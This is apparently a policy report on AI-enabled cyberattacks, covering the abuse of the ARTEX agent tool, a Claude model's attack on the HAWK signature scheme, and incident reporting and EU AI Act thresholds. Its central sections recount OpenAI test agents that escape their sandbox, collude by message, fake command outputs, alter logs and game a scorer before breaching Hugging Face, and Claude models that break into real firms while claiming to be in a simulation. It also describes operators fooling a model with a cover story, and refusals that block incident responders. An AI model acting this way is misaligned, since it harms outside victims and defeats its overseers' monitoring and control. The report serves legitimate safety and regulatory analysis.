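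Still, Anthropic could read the attackers' requests to Claude, which victims cannot do, and it disclosed embarrassing details, including how easily the operators fooled its model. The autonomy percentage deserves some scepticism, but the method has become much easier to believe because other groups were openly working this way a year later.

### The evidence from autumn 2026

Much of the autumn's evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing. In this kind of testing, security specialists break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user sets a goal, and an AI agent pursues it with hacking tools. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse,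 but copies kept spreading. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total can't be read as the number of attackers.

Individual cases give the clearest picture of what such tools add. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state, Storm-0940, had used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another China-based group, Vapor Panda, which targeted over 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. That success rate, below 5%, can still be worthwhile for an attacker if each attempt costs little.

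*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike case from Argentina that bears on how much skill attackers need when they use AI. The attacker named a healthcare organisation and asked the AI to find a way in. Ninety minutes later, it had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, the same type of mistake as in MOVEit. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui stressed how rudimentary the instructions were. A beginner could presumably have typed them, but so could an expert saving time, and somebody had to build the software around the model. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, was more cautious in remarks reported by The Record, a security news site, and spoke of AI helping "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

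On 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC receives reports from organisations in many sectors, so it is well placed to notice a trend. But a rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean an equal rise in total attacks. If a gang that was going to attack anyway switches to ARTEX, the AI-assisted count goes up by one and the total stays the same. This may help explain why, as late as 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws. Another possible reason is that victims often take weeks to discover and report a break-in.

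Japan has the opposite problem, with good totals but little information about the cause. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives figures from the country's privacy regulator, which received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October. It had received 303 in all of September and, by subtraction, about 190 a month from April to August. The daily rate in October was therefore around five times September's. The often-quoted total of 260 million victims is less useful because it counts many people more than once and exceeds Japan's population. However, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

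Xinhua's article does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as AI-powered, but the regulator's totals can't confirm that, because it counts breaches and not the tools behind them. A single flaw in popular software, or a break-in at one supplier whose customers all had to file reports, could produce a similar jump. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* (2026) suggests that AI has removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. This makes sense for fraudulent emails, but exploiting a flaw in a website takes much less Japanese. The surge came while ARTEX was spreading, so AI is a plausible cause, but how much of the increase it explains is unknown.

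The FBI's warning of 5 December has a firmer link to AI, but it names no victims and gives no count of incidents. It describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide, using tools that automate the work from scouting to data theft. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence", as a presidential order requires. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

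Investigators can sometimes recognise ARTEX from the traces it leaves, which shows that the attacker used AI but not that the attack would have failed without it. The technology outages at US agencies that autumn were not necessarily caused by AI attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, though the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

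Security companies also disagree about the scale. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms blame AI for more work than they can handle, while others don't see the same strain.

### HAWK and flaws that nobody knew about

The autumn attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. The best evidence that AI can find new ones comes from cryptography, the mathematics of codes and signatures. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, was designed to stay secure even against quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000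 in computing.

Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

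The HAWK case scores very high on novelty, since specialists had looked for exactly this kind of weakness and missed it. The comparison of 60 hours with two years is less meaningful, because nobody knows how many hours the reviewers spent or how much their published work helped the model. An expert also worked with the model, so the case does not show that a beginner could have done the same. The cost of a hundred thousand dollars would deter most petty criminals, but an intelligence agency could easily afford it.

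Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so finding the flaw harmed no one and may have prevented a bad standard. A criminal who wants a hospital's patient records has easier options than breaking a signature scheme, as the case in Argentina shows. But a model that can find a mathematical flaw that experts missed in two years of checking can probably find flaws in ordinary software that hardly anyone has checked.

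### How worried to be

Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop in September that the bureau was seeing "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by both criminals and states, and that the increase had not yet peaked. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

Yet NCSC officials are rather calm about the attacks so far. They wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, that the AI agents used tools already available to ordinary attackers, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents also generate conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders spot them. But they add speed, low cost, thoroughness and the ability to learn at once from a failed attempt.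 This fits an NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems.

Horne and his officials do not contradict each other, because an old weakness becomes more dangerous when an attacker is sure to look for it. Suppose a company has 200 systems exposed to the internet and one of them has a serious flaw. A human attacker who tries ten at random has a 5% chance of picking the flawed one. An agent that tries all 200 is certain to reach it, even though the company's security is no worse than before.

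"Preventable" also makes the job sound easier than it is. Organisations have had most of this advice for years without following it, often because updating an old system is expensive or may break something. Whitehouse expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Johnson reports that widespread patching seems to have contributed to the recent US outages, so a hospital that installs every update within hours may cause some of the disruption it is trying to avoid. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush.

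The NCSC can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, and a quiet attack through an unknown flaw is the most likely to be missed. Its officials also warn that future tools may be stealthier. Their calm assessment is still the better guide to what a typical company should do this month, which is to find its forgotten systems, patch them and remove old credentials. But HAWK and the solved hacking range are good reasons not to assume that this will be enough next year.

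Attackers may also keep their lead for a while. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a company that lets an agent reconfigure its own network could shut down its business by mistake. The company will therefore usually want a person to approve the changes.

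### Why developers can't simply remove the skill

Developers cannot easily build a model that helps defenders but is useless to attackers, because hacking is a dual-use skill, meaning it can serve good or bad purposes. Programmers and attackers both have to recognise a SQL injection flaw, whether to fix it or to exploit it. Penetration testers even send the same requests as criminals, which is why the spies' cover story worked on Claude.

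Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of the ability comes from general skill at programming and planning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. However, the share of the test that the model fails doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and the overall score doesn't show whether the tasks it fails are the most dangerous ones. The model is also open-weight, so a capable attacker could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

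The more common approach is to keep the skill and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusals can also block defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems by OpenAI's models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the evidence with leading US models, which reportedly would not process it. The evidence consisted of attack commands and exploit code, and the models could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines, which also kept any stolen credentials in the evidence from reaching another company.

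Attackers can avoid refusals more easily than an honest company can, because they can pick whichever model refuses least. Loui says many groups manage well with older open-weight models, such as those from China's DeepSeek, and start a new session if the model refuses. ThreatDown, a security company, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face advertised as having no guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Such models are clearly easy to find, though ThreatDown has products to sell and the fake OpenAI project showed that download counts can be inflated.

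Safeguards on commercial models still provide some protection. The spies of 2025 had to disguise their requests, and Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts because they were using its service. No provider monitors attackers who run a model on their own computers. The NCSC also says that some attackers buy access to AI models from illegal resellers. They would have little reason to pay if free models were just as good, so making commercial models harder to misuse probably hinders them.

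The obvious remedy is to check who is asking as well as what they ask. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, said in July that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the refusals. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. A small hospital would need approval before an attack, since it can't wait for an application to go through while someone is copying its files. The developer would also have to verify the applicant's identity, because anyone can claim to work for a security company. Kelley advises organisations to keep a vetted model on their own machines as a backup. It would be wise to test the model first on the records of an old incident, to check that it can do the job and won't refuse.

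## Investigating and reporting an incident

When Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 break-in at the company, they did not know who had attacked them. The attacker was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of the agents' abilities. The agents got out of their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the tasks, and broke in to look for them.

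Anyone who runs an AI system that causes a breach has to notice the problem, stop the system, trace what it did, tell the people affected, tell the authorities and publish an account. The Hugging Face case is a good one to plan from because both companies described it in detail. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of internet access that the rules of the test forbid |
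| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion takes place, reaching Hugging Face's own servers on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in |
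| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI treats this separately because it did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, and reports no effect on OpenAI customers' data.

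### Noticing and stopping

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The first was the sighting in late May. The second came on 27 June, when the monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced this to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were passing messages to one another, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The third came by 5 July, when the agents' traffic had crashed an internal service. Responders found that the agents had given themselves administrator access to it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

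The people who saw the early signs did not run the July response. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the crash did not grasp the significance of the messages. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) also emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed. Repairing the crashed server was a natural response, but it closed only the routes that the agents had already used, and the same models went back to work still prone to look for new ones.

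The response on 19 July was faster but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's log, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. If they had paused the test within half an hour of the alert, the agents would probably not have got those secrets. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, which is a good reason to keep a second set of records elsewhere.

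According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, whereas the new rule would have required staff to pause it unless they could show that it was safe. False alarms will sometimes interrupt expensive work under this rule.

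OpenAI also has software that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident, so the estimate, like a test of a filter on old attacks, is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one. Besides, OpenAI did get an alert on 27 June, but nobody acted on it.

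Stopping every copy of the models took longer than stopping the test. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Before an incident starts, a company needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running.

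Investigators also have to look for anything the agents left for each other. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different internal model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had stored where others could read it, and used the key to make itself an administrator. Restarting the agents would not have removed the key.

### Tracing what the agents did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days by using AI for much of the analysis. They could tell that agents had carried it out, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs on an outside system that the agents had used as a base.

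OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could make the connection quickly once they compared records, which is a strong argument for sharing technical traces early, even if only in private.

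Investigators also have to consider whether the agents have tampered with the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Around 1,200 agents used the message system between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were trying to trick the automatic scorer into accepting answers obtained by cheating.

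Some agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Over 7% of the transcripts contained such false outputs, though the ones the investigators saw were all obvious tests of the method. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators' transcripts did not come from those logs. If OpenAI had kept its only records where the agents could edit them, the investigation would have been much less reliable.

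### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, days after the intrusion. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, and said it was still working out whether customers' data was affected. The early notice meant users could protect themselves before a full explanation was available.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day it found the connection. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

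The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

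A fourth incident emerged in August, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. In every case, the model was attempting an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
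| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious code package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

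Anthropic published an account within a week of starting its first search. The main delay came earlier, when nobody checked the records for months. The July search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

OpenAI took longer to notify the Australian government than it took to notify Hugging Face. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, on 18 June. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files, but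 that OpenAI found no evidence that it reached any individual's records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Delays within the government also contributed to the confusion, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal them.

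The known damage was small, but for 84 days OpenAI did not warn the agency to check its systems. Organisations often delete old logs, so a victim who is told late may be unable to verify the developer's account. It therefore makes sense for developers to notify a likely victim as soon as they reasonably suspect an incident, even if they cannot yet explain what happened.

### Publishing an account

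OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was prompt but left out important facts, including the sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. The sighting and the alert appeared five weeks later in the technical report, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) led with them. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

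Outside checks make a company's account more credible, but the company usually decides what the outsiders may check. METR and Redwood took no payment and could read the agents' raw reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of its response. These were the subjects most likely to embarrass OpenAI. CrowdStrike helped validate the technical findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

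In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the models suitable goals and behaviour. This first account was flawed because it largely accepted the models' statements, in their reasoning, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September.

Anthropic's researchers took the record of the Mythos 5 incident, changed the evidence the model saw at various points, and let it continue from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had been reckless.

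Anthropic was right to publish quickly and then to correct itself. But a first account is safer if it describes only what the system did and when, and leaves the reasons for later. Investigators need to test a model's own explanation of its behaviour before relying on it.

### Poor isolation or a new hazard

Many security specialists see little new in these incidents. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI put models trained to find and exploit flaws in an environment that was never built to hold hostile code. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials for an internal service, so they were not properly isolated from each other. Browser designers have assumed for years that any single barrier will eventually fail, so they add others behind it.

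SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar case, calling the techniques mundane and pointing out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals, so the test measured their maximum capability rather than their normal behaviour. It also warns that a company gains some publicity from announcing that its model is dangerously capable. The warning was fair in July, when OpenAI had published only a preliminary account, but the outside investigation has since confirmed much of the agents' behaviour.

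Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI's staff had several warnings and let the work continue. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In the first three, the models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

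The other reading is that these incidents reveal a new hazard, because the models pursued a task through systems that nobody had directed them to target. OpenAI asked its agents to solve exercises, and the agents targeted Hugging Face on their own. A badly isolated file server can be used to break into another company, but only if somebody uses it that way.

The pattern of tasks supports this reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not succeed legitimately tried increasingly extreme methods. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings in ways OpenAI had not intended, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

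The agents' written reasoning suggests that at least some of them recognised the problem. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as justification. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure until a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted permission to proceed. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". All of them had access to the same poorly isolated service, so poor isolation alone does not explain why some attacked and others didn't.

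The best evidence comes from an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August and that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions. Isolation did not fail in this case, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. As in the other incidents, it was running without the usual cyber safeguards.

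Newer models seem to do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' outputs described the scenario as a simulation, which was correct this time.

The second reading is therefore more accurate about the cause, though the first is more useful for preventing a repeat. Proper isolation would have stopped most of these incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. But a team that sees only a network fault will repair the network and restart the models, as OpenAI did on 7 July. If an agent has tried to get around its limits, the team should treat that as an incident, even without damage or a human attacker, and find out why the agent did it before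 running the model again.

### Who must report what, and by when

Companies have so far mostly decided for themselves when to disclose incidents publicly, but four sets of rules contain deadlines for reporting them to the authorities. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the deadline in days. The other three are NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important organisations, which member states implement through their own laws; SB 53, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models; and the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models.

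| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement in such a breach, or 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure; updates at least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
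| NIS2 | The organisation whose systems or services suffer the incident, to its national response team or authority | Significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of that notification |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
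| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred; in force from 1 January 2027 |

Applied to the Hugging Face breach, the rules give the following dates. They assume that OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July and that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 13 July. (Its notice says only "earlier this week".)

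| Rule | First report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 25 July, from OpenAI | Probably, if the Act covers the models |
| NIS2 | Early warning on 14 July and notification on 16 July, from Hugging Face | Probably, if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider under the directive |
| California's SB 53 | 4 August, from OpenAI | Doubtful |
| New York's RAISE Act | 23 July, from OpenAI | No, because it was not yet in force |

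The code of practice fits the case best because its list of serious breaches includes cyberattacks. OpenAI's public announcement came four days before the deadline, but a blog post is not a report to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but METR and Redwood attribute only about 5% of the activity to it.

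The NIS2 directive requires the victim to report an incident. Hugging Face published its notice on the day its fuller notification would have been due, but the notice mentions only a report to law enforcement, which would not satisfy the directive. The final report would have been due by 16 August. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face could have met all these deadlines without finding out whose agents had attacked it.

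California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The last clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But OpenAI found that the agents mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer and rarely its staff, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the clause. New York's law has a shorter deadline but largely follows California's definitions, so it would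 leave the same doubt.

All of these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so they do little about a company that does not look for incidents. Anthropic could not have reported its January incident before August because it did not know about it. A deadline measured in hours is useful only if the company must also keep its records and check them regularly.

The rules also barely cover near misses. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services, but the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If the takeover had counted as a serious breach under the code, the first report would have been due on 10 July, one day before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. A regulator would have had very little time to act, but writing the report might have made OpenAI's managers ask what the agents had been doing. An agent gaining administrator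 access without permission seems serious enough to report, though requiring a report of every failed escape could overwhelm a regulator with trivial cases.

None of the four rules sets a deadline for a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model broke into its systems. A report to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento in June would have helped the Australian agency only if the regulators had passed it on.

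## Deciding which systems a rule covers

OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face breach to EU regulators depended partly on whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Every security rule has to define which systems it covers. A definition that is too narrow leaves out dangerous systems, while one that is too broad makes a university lab or a shop with a chatbot do paperwork meant for companies like Google. If the definition is vague, companies can argue about whether the rule applies to them instead of complying.

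### Five triggers for a legal duty

Legislators usually tie a duty to one or more of five facts:

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations | Efficient small models, and skill that comes from working longer on each answer | Use a large model to teach a smaller one |
| Tested capability | The AI Act's "high impact capabilities" | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out | Test less, or less well |
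| Intended use | The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring | What an attacker can make the system do | Rule out the sensitive use in the instructions |
| Company size | Annual revenue, in California's SB 53 | Small companies with powerful models | Move the model to a company with little revenue, unless the law counts affiliates |
| Actual harm | Deaths, injuries or very large losses, in SB 53 | Near misses, and harm that nobody has noticed | Avoid looking for harm |

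Regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) is only a rough guide to that. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.

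Tests measure something closer to the danger, but if discovering a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns of a similar incentive. If a reporting duty applies only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company may assess the risk badly or not at all.

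Harm is the easiest trigger to justify, but a rule that applies only after harm has occurred comes too late to prevent it. And as Arnold and Llerena point out, if companies have to report only disasters, the government will learn little it didn't already know.

### The EU's threshold

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

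For a typical language model, the Commission's guidelines offer a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because the computer needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is over. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

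Developers now get much of a model's skill from training it after it has learned to predict text, for example on programming problems. The guidelines require them to count this later training and the computing they use to generate private training data. The smaller model in the example would cross the threshold with about 11% more training. But a little well-chosen training can add a lot of skill, so total computing is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

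The rule for other companies is looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that is 6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a new model with over 60 billion parameters on the same data. Dangerous changes can take far less compute, as with Katie Paxton-Fear's backdoor, which cost her under $100.

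The count also leaves out the computation used to train the larger model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger model's capability and remain below the threshold. The guidelines may partly close this gap because they treat a developer's further work on a model as part of the same model, but that would not help if a different company did the distilling.

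The threshold also doesn't include the computing a model uses after training. Many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. Claude Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK, the proposed signature standard, and none of that computing would count. The number of copies running at once doesn't count either, although about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

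### Moving a model across the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. The Commission can also consider the model's autonomy and use of tools, which should help it identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

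Designation takes effect more slowly, though. The extra duties apply automatically to a model that crosses the threshold, but they apply to a designated model only from the day the Commission informs its developer. The Commission also has to find out about the model, and a developer whose estimate comes to 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations has no duty to report it.

A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the category, but the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. This is sensible because a developer can switch safeguards off, as OpenAI did for its tests on ExploitGym.

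A harder problem is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028 if the hospital hasn't improved its security, but by then the model's developer could argue that it is no longer among the most advanced.

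### How the Act treats agents

The AI Act has no separate definition of an agent. The European Commission argues in its answers to common questions that the Act doesn't need one. A typical agent contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

The Act's rules for systems depend mostly on intended use. If a company uses its email assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant is likely to count as high-risk, which would require its provider to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. If the assistant summarises messages and pays suppliers, it probably isn't high-risk. The company might have to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but the Act would impose few other duties for the system. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed,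 that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

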